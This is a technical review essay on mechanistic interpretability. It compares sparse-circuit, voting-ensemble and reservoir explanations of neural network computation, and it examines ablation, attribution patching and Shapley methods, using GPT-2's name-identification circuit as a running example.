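# Sparse circuits, voting ensembles and reservoirs: how neural networks distribute computation

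## What do the three hypotheses claim?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gives better outputs on examples. The trained network often works very well, but nobody can tell how it works by looking at the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by taking a trained network apart and describing, in terms people can follow, what its parts do.

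The three hypotheses are different explanations of how a neural network divides up the work when it completes a sentence or adds two numbers. Under the sparse-circuit hypothesis, a few parts do the job in sequence. Under the ensemble hypothesis, a great many parts each supply a little evidence or a narrow rule, and the answer depends on the total. Under the reservoir-like hypothesis, the inside of the network holds a large stock of general-purpose signals, and a trained last stage picks out the answer from them.

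This grouping is a way to organize the debate, and most people in it use other terms. No published text seems to compare all three accounts. The closest is *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), which compares three ways for the layers of a language model to share work: compositional assembly, procedural assembly and ensemble averaging. It rules out compositional assembly for most layers on most data, and it does not consider reservoirs.

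### From a sentence to a score

Most readers would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on 100,000 such sentences. The right name outscored the other one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 points on average. A lead of 3.56 points makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

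GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream. Each token's vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

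Attention heads and neurons both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For example, it can move information from the position of "Mary" to the final "to". GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. A neuron works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Here, "component" means any part that a researcher can score or remove, such as a neuron, a head, a whole layer, a single connection or a learned feature.

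After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector $u_w$ for every word $w$ in its vocabulary. The result is a score for each word, which researchers call a logit. Since the final vector is a sum, the score is one too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out:

$$\text{score}(w) = x_0 \cdot u_w + \sum_{\text{heads}} a_h \cdot u_w + \sum_{\text{layers}} m_l \cdot u_w$$

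Here $x_0$ is the vector of the last token before the first layer, $a_h$ is what head $h$ added at that position, and $m_l$ is the total that the neurons of layer $l$ added. Before the comparison, the model rescales the final vector to a standard size. For any one input the scale is a fixed number, so the sum still holds, but changing one component changes the scale for all the others.

A term in this sum may depend on earlier terms, so the formula doesn't prove that transformers are ensembles. For example, a late head may add a lot to the score of "Mary" only because an earlier head has marked "John" as a repeat. Ferrando and colleagues show this dependence with a model stripped down to two heads, each a plain matrix ($W_1$ and $W_2$), whose final vector is $x + xW_1 + xW_2 + xW_1W_2$. They present this expansion as an ensemble of shallow networks, but its last term is a two-step chain,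 which a circuit requires. The architecture doesn't determine which terms are large, so that has to be measured.

### Scoring parts and removing them

An attribution is a score for how much a component contributed to an output. The simplest kind is the component's own term in the sum, so a head that adds 1.2 to "Mary" and 0.2 to "John" has an attribution of 1.0 for Mary's lead over John. This misses components that affect the output only through other components, such as the head that marks the repeat. Methods based on gradients, which estimate how the output would change if an internal value changed slightly, detect these components too. They can also score every connection in the model at once, but they treat the network as if it were linear.

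The effective number of contributors measures how widely attribution is spread across components. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each component's share of the total. It equals 1 if one component has all the attribution and N if N components share it equally. Shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter give about 2.7.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. Suppose a head near the end of the network adds to the score of "Mary". Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over sentences of the same shape with three unrelated names. The head's output then still indicates that a name comes next, but not which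 name. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other sentence, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the shop, Naomi gave a drink to". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen sentences, so the choice of sentences partly determines which task the experiment tests.

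A circuit is a subset of components and connections claimed to carry out a given task, such as a head that detects the second "John", a head that copies "Mary", and the connection between them. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. If "Mary" leads "John" by 4 points in the full model and by 3 with only the circuit left running, the circuit is 75% faithful. Miller and colleagues found that such percentages are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about the ablation. Researchers also partly choose which connections a circuit includes. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), they generally rank connections by attribution and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%.

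*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property that the network tracks, such as "this name has occurred before". Each feature gets its own direction across many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. Many features can fit because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The paper illustrates this with a toy network that compresses five features $x$ into two numbers, $h = Wx$, and reconstructs them as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where ReLU turns negative values into zero. The overlap produces small false readings, but ReLU can remove many of them if few features are active at once.

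The usual sign of superposition is a neuron that responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. This is weak evidence because such neurons could have other causes. Features might not line up with individual neurons even when there are no more features than neurons, or noise during training could spread one feature over several neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

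### The sparse-circuit hypothesis

In its strongest form, the sparse-circuit hypothesis is that for every task, one small set of components does the whole job. Each component has a distinct role, and the network fails at the task if any one of them is removed. On this account, the network does the name task by a short procedure: some attention heads register the names in the sentence, others detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name. Wang and colleagues proposed a procedure like this for GPT-2 small and identified a set of heads that they claim carries it out.

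Few researchers defend the strong form in full. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) defines the "circuits hypothesis" as the claim that networks implement composable subgraphs which people can reverse-engineer, without specifying their size. Small size is an aim of circuit analysis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes as a search for minimal subnetworks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports small circuits that are sufficient for simple behaviours, in models trained to have few connections. Sufficiency does not show that the circuits are necessary, and most models have not been trained this way.

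The strong form is false if the smallest faithful set includes a large part of the network, if several sets with little overlap do the task equally well, or if members of the set can be removed without hurting performance. It is also false if different inputs use different mechanisms, but this is harder to notice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* argues that the standard methods rely on the assumption that each task has one mechanism, because they average attributions over all the examples of a task and return a single circuit. If GPT-2 handled sentences that begin "Mary and John" differently from sentences that begin "John and Mary", such a method would still return one circuit for both.

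### Two kinds of ensemble: voting and lookup

In a voting ensemble, many components contribute weak and partly wrong evidence on every input, and their sum determines the answer. In the name task, for example, 400 components might each add 0.01 to Mary's lead on average, with a random error of about 0.05. Any one of them would favour "Mary" only 58% of the time. If their errors are independent, the average lead grows 400-fold to 4 while the error grows only 20-fold (the square root of 400) to 1, so the total is wrong about three times in 100,000. The network can therefore detect the repeated "John" reliably only by summing many components.

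One source of the term "voting" is *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a study of small networks that learn clock arithmetic. It describes a "majority-voting" scheme in which each neuron gives a biased estimate of the answer and the biases cancel when the estimates are summed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues for a related claim about language models, the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. Because a score is approximately a sum over connections, quite different subsets of connections can reach nearly the same total, and so produce the same decision if it has some margin.

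The voting account fails if a handful of components contribute most of the sum, or if most components are inactive on any given input. It also fails if the components share the same errors, because four hundred of them would then be no more accurate than one. Evidence for voting therefore has to show that the components don't share errors, as well as that their contributions are many and small.

A lookup ensemble also has many members, but only a few contribute on any one input, because each is a narrow rule that applies when its pattern is present. Elhage and colleagues found something close to this in a transformer with a single layer of attention heads and no neurons. It works as an ensemble of tables whose entries have the form "if this word came earlier and that word is here now, raise the score of this next word". For example, one entry raises the score of "mind" when "keep" came earlier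 and the current word is "in". Neurons can be read in a similar way, which Ferrando and colleagues trace to earlier work. On this reading, a neuron's input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value stored under that key. A lookup account of the name task would need rules such as "if 'Mary' came earlier and 'John gave' is near the end, raise the score of 'Mary'", with others for other names and verbs.

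This account is false if the same components perform the computation whatever the names are. It also becomes doubtful if the model succeeds with pairs of names so rare that training is unlikely to have built rules for them.

Voting and lookup look alike when attributions are averaged over many sentences. If a model has 1,000 rules and each matches one sentence in 200, a given sentence triggers about five of them. But in the average, all 1,000 rules have small, roughly equal scores, just as 1,000 voters would. Telling voting from lookup therefore requires attributions for individual inputs.

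### The reservoir-like hypothesis

Reservoir computing keeps a large, usually random pool of interacting units fixed and trains only the output layer. *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (2025) applies it to text, predicting one character at a time, and finds that fully trained transformers predict better but reservoirs take fewer resources to train and run. Some neuroscientists have looked for the same principle in the brain. *Evolutionary aspects of Reservoir Computing* (2018) reviews the idea that cortical circuits work this way, with the great variety among neurons as one piece of evidence.

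The reservoir-like hypothesis is that most of a language model's internal features are generic, meaning that they would exist even if the model never had to do the task in question, and that a trained readout (the map from internal activity to the output) extracts the answer from them. An ordinary language model is not literally a reservoir, since training changes every layer of it. In the name task, the stream at the final "to" might hold hundreds of mixed signals about recent words, repetition and grammar, none of them there specifically to find indirect objects. The readout would weight these signals so that "Mary" gets the highest score.

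*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) shows that the reservoir hypothesis is plausible. Its experiments trained only a transformer's input and output embeddings, the tables that turn words into vectors and vectors into scores, and left the layers between them random. The models still learned a range of tasks, including arithmetic and memorisation. The result would be stronger evidence if only the output table had been trained, because training the input table lets words enter the random layers in whatever form suits the task.

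For a given task, the reservoir hypothesis is false if the readout depends on features that appear only when training includes that task. It is also less appealing if a random network of the same size, with a well-trained readout, performs far worse than the trained network. Finding that some fact can be decoded from the network's activity cannot refute the hypothesis or support it much. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. A good enough decoder may succeed even though the pond makes no use of the word. A reservoir is like the pond, but with a decoder built in as its readout. Much can be decoded from its activity, though very little of that information is there for a purpose.

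### Representation, division of work and redundancy

How a network represents information, how it divides up computation and how much redundancy it has are separate questions. Throughout the debate, evidence about one is often used as evidence about another, a confusion the pond example illustrates.

A network may store the fact that "John" has occurred twice in one neuron or in a direction spread over a thousand. Either way, one head may write the fact and one other head may use it, which would be a sparse circuit. So superposition is not evidence for an ensemble. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* accordingly treats the superposition hypothesis and the circuits hypothesis as two claims, and it also separates storing features in superposition from computing with them while they overlap. Representation does affect the size of a circuit, since one with ten learned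 features may involve thousands of neurons, so calling a circuit "small" means little unless the unit is specified. Researchers disagree about which unit to use. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that plain neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from learned features.

Redundancy is separate from the number of components a computation uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits that run in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Both circuits can be very sparse, yet removing one changes nothing, and a researcher who found only that one would have a faithful but incomplete account. A voting ensemble also survives the loss of a few members, but because the remaining votes still add up to a large enough sum. A lookup ensemble may have hundreds of members and no redundancy, because each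 rule is the only one for its inputs. Circuits with different structures may also implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted structurally distinct circuits for a text-copying task from the Pythia family of language models. In all but the smallest models, the connections shared by most of those circuits recovered at least 99% of the accuracy.

### More than one account can be true of the same model

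The hypotheses exclude one another only at a given scale. Suppose the name task runs in steps, and ten heads carry out the last one, each adding 0.4 to Mary's lead. The model is a circuit between the steps, because the copying heads can't tell the names apart unless earlier heads detect the repeated "John". The last step is itself a vote, and removing one head reduces the lead by a tenth. Wang and colleagues found several heads of each type in GPT-2 small. Some of the steps could also be lookups, and the early layers could supply generic features that a circuit in later layers uses for a specific purpose.

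Depth also matters. The one-layer model of Elhage and colleagues amounts to a set of tables. Their two-layer model has heads that use the output of earlier heads to choose where to attend, and they compare it to a computer program running an algorithm. Both models use the same kind of head and add the heads' outputs together.

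## What should attribution and ablation show under each hypothesis?

Imagine a network with 100 components that chooses between two answers. Its margin on an input is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, so it answers correctly when the margin is above zero. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Suppose an engineer builds this network four times: as a sparse circuit, a voting ensemble, a lookup ensemble and a reservoir. To begin with, removing a component means setting its output to zero, and the other components carry on as before. (In real language models, later components often make up part of the loss.)

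### A chain of three components

Three components do the task in sequence, and the other 97 play no part in it. Removing any one of the three lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, while removing 50 of the others leaves it at 100%.

If the researcher removes 50 components at random, the chance that all three links survive is

$$\frac{50}{100}\times\frac{49}{99}\times\frac{48}{98}\approx 0.12$$

Accuracy is therefore 100% in 12% of draws and 50% in the other 88%, for an average of 56%. No single draw has an accuracy of 56%, so a researcher should look at each draw separately.

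The attribution profile of a three-link chain depends on the scoring method. If a component's score is the margin lost when that component is removed, each link's score equals the whole margin, so each has a third of the total score and the effective number of contributors is 3. If the score is the component's own term in the output sum, the last link has the entire score and the effective number is 1.

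### A hundred voters

In the voting version, each component adds an amount to the margin that varies from input to input, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The amounts are independent across components. With $n$ components, the margin has mean $0.2n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$, so

$$\text{accuracy}(n)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2\,n}{\sqrt{n}}\right)=\Phi(0.2\sqrt{n})$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed variable lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. This gives 97.7% with all 100 voters, 92.1% with 50 and 73.6% with ten. Removing one voter costs about 0.05 percentage points, which an experiment on a few thousand inputs couldn't detect.

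Now suppose the voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another. The variance of the sum grows from $n$ to $n(1+0.1(n-1))$, and $n$ voters are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+0.1(n-1)}$$

independent ones. That is about nine for 100 voters and about eight and a half for 50. Accuracy starts at 73% and halving the network brings it to 72%. However many voters the engineer adds, they never amount to more than ten independent ones. A network that hardly suffers from losing half its parts may therefore have parts that mostly repeat each other's mistakes, and its robustness says little about how well it averages out errors.

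### A hundred rules

In the lookup version, each component is a rule that handles 1% of the inputs and does nothing on the rest. Removing one rule turns 1% of the answers into guesses, so accuracy falls to 99.5%. Removing 50 rules turns half of the answers into guesses and leaves the other half unchanged, so accuracy falls to 75%.

Averaged over many inputs, each rule has 1% of the attribution, so the effective number is 100, the same as for the voters, but on any single input the effective number is 1.

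### A pool of random features

For the reservoir, suppose ten numbers $s$ describe everything relevant about an input. Each of the 100 components computes a fixed random mixture of them, $f_i = a_i \cdot s$, without noise. The right answer depends on whether some other mixture, $w \cdot s$, is positive. The readout is a weighted sum of the $f_i$, trained to reproduce $w \cdot s$.

If the researcher refits the readout to the features that remain, almost any ten features are enough for a perfect score, because they give ten linear equations in ten unknowns. With nine features, the refitted readout gets only a little over 90% right (if the ten numbers are independent and normally distributed).

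A frozen readout loses accuracy when features are removed, because training set its weights for all 100. The size of the loss depends on the weights. The features carry only ten independent numbers, so many settings of the 100 weights give identical answers in the intact network. With the smallest weights that work, a frozen readout gets about 91% right on a random 50 features and 76% on a random ten. If the weights are large and cancel one another, removing half the features disrupts the cancellation, and accuracy can fall close to 50%.

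Ten features are enough only if they are noiseless. If each had its own independent error, the readout would need many features to average out the errors, and the reservoir would also be a voting ensemble.

| Version | Effective number, averaged over inputs | Accuracy after removing one | Accuracy after removing a random 50 | Effect of removing 50 on each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 3 | 50% for a link, 100% for an outsider | 56% on average (100% or 50% in any one draw) | All answers survive or all become guesses |
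| Independent voters | 100 | 97.7%, as before | 92.1% | Margins shrink by half on average, and some change sign |
| Voters with error correlation 0.1 | 100 | 73%, as before | 72% | Margins shrink by half on average, and some change sign |
| Rules | 100 | 99.5% | 75% | Half the answers are untouched, half become guesses |
| Random features, frozen readout | About 33 with the smallest weights | About 99% with the smallest weights | About 91% with the smallest weights, near 50% with large cancelling ones | Nearly every margin changes |
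| Random features, refitted readout | Depends on the new weights | 100% | 100% | No answer changes |

In the table, independent voters and a frozen reservoir with small weights both keep a little over 90% accuracy after losing half their parts. Refitting distinguishes them because it restores the reservoir to 100% but doesn't improve the voters, whose equal weights were already the best possible.

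### Two components that can replace each other

If the middle link of the chain has a duplicate that can do the same job, removing either copy doesn't change accuracy, but removing both lowers it to 50%. A researcher who removes components one at a time will therefore identify only two of the 100 as necessary, and will miss the middle step even though the network can't work without it. Testing every pair would reveal the duplicates, but it takes 4,950 experiments instead of 100 and would still miss a step that any of three components can perform.

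A better score for single components doesn't solve this. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it. No score computed from these quantities in the intact model can then distinguish the two. Their remedy is to remove the known part first and see which other components start to matter. For two components whose separate removals cost $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ and whose joint removal costs $\delta_{12}$, the quantity to look at is the interaction

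$$I_{12}=\delta_{12}-\delta_1-\delta_2$$

Suppose the whole margin is 1. The twins have an interaction of $1-0-0=1$. Two links of a chain have an interaction of $1-1-1=-1$, because removing the second link does no further damage. Two voters have an average interaction of zero, because their separate effects of 0.2 add up to their joint effect of 0.4. Interactions therefore distinguish cases that look alike when components are removed one at a time.

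*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) applies a related measure to ten heads of GPT-2 small on the name task, mean-ablating them in different combinations. Heads with the same role, such as two that copy names, were mostly redundant, and a pair that works in sequence was mostly complementary. But the strongest redundancy was between an induction head (which continues repeated patterns) and a head that detects duplicate words, so heads with different roles can still be redundant.

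The result also depends on whether the experiment removes a component from a working run or inserts its value into a run that gives the wrong answer, a contrast Nanda draws in *Attribution Patching*. If the task needs both A and B, removing either breaks it and inserting just one does nothing. If either A or B is enough, removing one does nothing, but inserting one restores the answer. An insertion would have exposed the twins, provided the rest of the chain was working.

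Interactions also depend on what the researcher measures. The independent voters never compensate for each other, but removing many at once lowers accuracy by more than the sum of their individual effects. The losses from removing each of 50 voters on its own sum to about 2.7 points, while removing all 50 together lowers accuracy by 5.6 points. For 90 voters, the figures are about 5 and 24. This happens because an answer flips only when its margin crosses zero, and the first few removals leave most margins far from zero.

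This weakens a result in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026). Ye trained small four-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers. Removing certain early components one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8. In one of the ten trained models, removing them one at a time raised accuracy by half a point on average, but removing them all reduced it from 73% to zero. Ye infers that the components compensate for one another, which may well be right. But the reported 14-fold excess compares the joint drop with the average drop for a single component, not with the sum of the single drops, and voters near a threshold would also produce some excess. Measuring margins instead of accuracy would rule out the threshold explanation.

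### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, offer a way to give the twins some credit. Start with every component removed, put them back in a random order, and record how much the performance $V$ rises when component $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which applies the idea to neurons, writes it as a sum over every subset $S$ of the other components:

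$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{S}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

In the chain with a twin, only four components matter, and they can be added in 24 orders. A twin makes a difference only if both other links are already in place and the other twin is not. This happens in two orders, so each twin gets 1/12 of the credit, whereas removing one component at a time would give it none. The other two links get 5/12 each.

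According to *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Shapley values are the only scores that sum to the total performance, give zero to components that never contribute, treat interchangeable components equally and add up across tasks. Leave-one-out scores, which come from removing one component at a time, lack this guarantee. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that they can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

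Calculating the values exactly means testing every subset of components. A network with 100 components has about $10^{30}$ subsets, so researchers estimate the values from a random sample. Exact calculation is practical only for a few components or inputs. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses the three inputs of a single attention head, the query, key and value, so there are only eight combinations to test. These inputs govern where the head attends and what it copies.

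Shapley values also can't distinguish between the hypotheses. If a task needs both A and B, each gets half of the credit, and each also gets half if either alone is enough. Each of the 100 voters gets 1%, and so does each of the 100 rules. Shapley values are a fair way to share credit once it is clear how a network works, but they average a component's effect over all combinations of the other components, which discards the differences that would show how the network works. Many of those combinations leave out most of the network, and a component's effect there may have little to do with its normal function.

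### How attribution patching works and where it fails

Testing components by removal takes at least one run of the model for each component and prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens (they count a neuron once at each position). Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The researcher runs the model on two matched prompts, such as two sentences that differ only in which name occurs twice. A backward pass on one of them then gives the slope of the margin $M$ with respect to every internal value $a_i$. The estimated effect of swapping in the other prompt's value $a_i'$ is the change times the slope:

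$$\hat{\Delta}_i=(a_i'-a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

If a head's output changes from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, this method is about 30,000 times faster than swapping each head's output at each position. He presents it as a way to find candidates to check with slower experiments.

The formula assumes that the margin is a straight-line function of each component's output. This is true for the 100 voters, so their estimates are exact. The estimates can be badly off when the function is flat at one end and steep in the middle, as it is for attention weights. This is called saturation. Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 99.75% because its matching score is 6, and on the other prompt the score would be −2. The curve is almost flat at 6, so the slope gives an estimated drop of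 2 percentage points. The actual drop is 88 points, to 12%. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the model.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a second kind of miss, which can occur when a component helps the answer directly but hurts it through later components. If the two effects are 1.00 and −0.90, the true total is 0.10, but a 10% error that turns −0.90 into −0.99 shrinks the estimate to 0.01. To catch such cases, they repeat the calculation with the gradient through one layer switched off at a time, and average the absolute values of the results.

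In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), attribution estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of single connections, and were on average about twice as large as those effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects in each of fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects duplicate names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution, low enough to drop out of a circuit.

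Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the component, and add a correction for how the slope itself changes:

$$\Delta\approx\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T}H\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the component's output and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the margin. Applying the correction in five small steps cut the error on the name task from 18% to 3% in GPT-2 small and from 20% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B. It helped much less with factual recall, where the error in Llama fell only from 53% to 49%. In one small model, applying the correction in a single large step more than doubled the error on the name task.

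Errors of this kind can make one hypothesis look like another. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. Suppose the three links of the chain each have a true score of 1, and a shared error adds 0.05 to the score of each of the 97 components outside the chain. The effective number of contributors rises from 3 to 19, and the sparse circuit starts to look like an ensemble. Zhang and colleagues measure a small sample of components exactly and shift all the other estimates by the median error in the sample, which reduced the average error by up to 26%. They caution that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee that a circuit built from them will work.

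### Signs and units change the count

The effective number of contributors has a weakness that the voters make plain. For contributions $c_i$ it is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum c_i\right)^2}{\sum c_i^2}$$

On a typical input, the contributions of the 100 independent voters add up to a margin of 20, with 42% of the voters favouring the wrong answer. The absolute values of the contributions add up to 81. The effective number is about 4 with signs and about 64 without. A rule-based network has an effective number of 1 on a single input either way. A researcher who uses single inputs to tell voting from lookup should therefore ignore the signs, because 4 and 1 are too close to distinguish them reliably.

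*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows that the number of components behind a language model's prediction depends heavily on how positive and negative contributions are counted. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with the same design as GPT-2 small and counted how many of its 46,080 components it takes to reach 90% of the total contribution to a prediction. The median was 53 when the total was the net sum, 11,974 when it included only positive contributions, and 23,971 when it ignored signs. Oskin treats the net count as the right one and argues that the contributions that cancel mostly maintain the residual stream rather than form part of the answer.

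The invented voters show that a few components can account for most of the net result without forming a small circuit. All 100 voters vote on every input, but on a typical input the top nine supply 90% of the net margin. It takes about 38 voters to reach 90% of the total positive contribution, and about 65 to reach 90% of the total when signs are ignored.

Removing components can't distinguish a small circuit from a large vote if the researcher chooses them separately for each input. In a vote, removing the ten or eleven voters that most strongly favoured the right answer would flip a typical decision, while removing ten at random would reduce the margin by only a tenth. Oskin reports the same contrast between top-ranked and random components, but a small circuit would produce it too. The two differ on the next input, where a chain depends on the same three components again but the leading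 voters are mostly different.

The choice of units affects the count just as much. If the 100 voters sit in ten layers of ten and the researcher scores whole layers, the averaged effective number falls from 100 to 10, though the network hasn't changed. Large units can also hide differences between tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks and finds that most of the components they share are MLP blocks, each of which contains all the neurons in a layer. Two tasks that used entirely different neurons in a block would still count as sharing it.

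### What replaces a removed component

The ablations so far have set a removed component's output to zero. Resample ablation instead replaces it with the component's output on some other input. If the researcher does this to 50 of the 100 independent voters, those 50 vote on the wrong input. Suppose A and B are the right answer equally often. Half the time, both inputs have the same right answer, and accuracy stays at 97.7%. The other half of the time, the replaced voters lean toward the wrong answer, so the average margin is zero and accuracy drops to 50%. Overall accuracy is about 74%, compared with 92% under zero ablation.

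Mean ablation can mislead in a different way, because its result depends on the reference inputs. If A and B are correct equally often in the reference inputs, each voter's average is zero, and accuracy again falls to 92%. If the reference inputs all have the same answer as the test inputs, the ablated voters still favour that answer by 0.2 on average, but without noise, so ablating half of the network would raise accuracy from 97.7% to 99.8%. Wang and colleagues avoided this in the name task by averaging over sentences with unrelated names.

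Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that damages the model's output least across the whole task. No other replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage, so any extra loss from such a replacement must be spoofing. They tested the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, most of the importance that the usual methods assign to a component is damage done by the replacement.

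Whether a circuit appears to work can depend on both the replacement method and the units being replaced. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also tested its text-copying circuits under zero ablation. In models with 410 million parameters or more, accuracy stayed between 35% and 90% when whole source components were removed, but was at most 0.5% when individual connections were removed. Under mean ablation, the full circuits kept 14% to 68% accuracy across all the models. But the core of shared connections, which had recovered nearly all the accuracy in the main experiments, fell to at most 0.5% in the larger models.

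## How small are the circuits found in ordinary language models?

The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the name task in 2022 contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, or 18%. They give a much smaller figure, 1.1%, because they count every head once at each word position and include each of the 26 at only one position. Both figures leave out the neurons, which remained active throughout the experiments.

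### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they named path patching. They ran the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but replaced one head's output along one route with its value from a sentence about three unrelated people. If Mary's lead over John fell sharply, the route mattered. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on.

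In the order in which the model runs them, the steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it is. Induction heads supply the same information by another path, with help from heads that attend to the previous word.
2. At the final "to", four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this record and steer the next group of heads away from both occurrences of "John".
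3. Three name-mover heads attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

Fairly specific evidence supports the separate roles. If a name mover attends fully to a name, that name is among its five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The first step mostly records a position rather than a name. Changing the recorded position reduced Mary's lead almost as much as tampering with the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect.

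The other heads fit the three steps less neatly. Two negative name movers lower Mary's score, perhaps because this limits the loss from confident mistakes. Eight backup heads copy names only when the usual name movers are removed.

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Its faithfulness was 87%, since Mary's lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10 points when only the circuit's heads kept their normal outputs. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting leads. The leads were similar when they removed a random selection of heads or a whole group. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the leads up to 3.09 points apart, so the circuit lacks something that the model can use. To test minimality, they checked that each head made a difference after some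 other heads were removed. Every head did, though some changed the lead by only about 1%.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, came within 0.1 points of the full model's lead. It is more faithful than the circuit with twice as many heads, but Wang and colleagues prefer the larger circuit because the simpler one fails the completeness test more often.

The analysis didn't break down what the neurons do. Removing the neurons from any one layer after the first did little harm, but removing them from all of those layers at once left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on a lot of computation that the analysis didn't count.

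Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit without removing anything. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. This is evidence for the first step of the circuit, but it doesn't show how many components carry it out.

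### Automated search

Tracing routes by hand is slow, so most later work selects circuits automatically by attribution. One common method, attribution patching with integrated gradients, reduces the saturation problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two prompts. Another, relevance patching (RelP), treats the non-linear steps as fixed multipliers for each prompt and requires only one backward pass.

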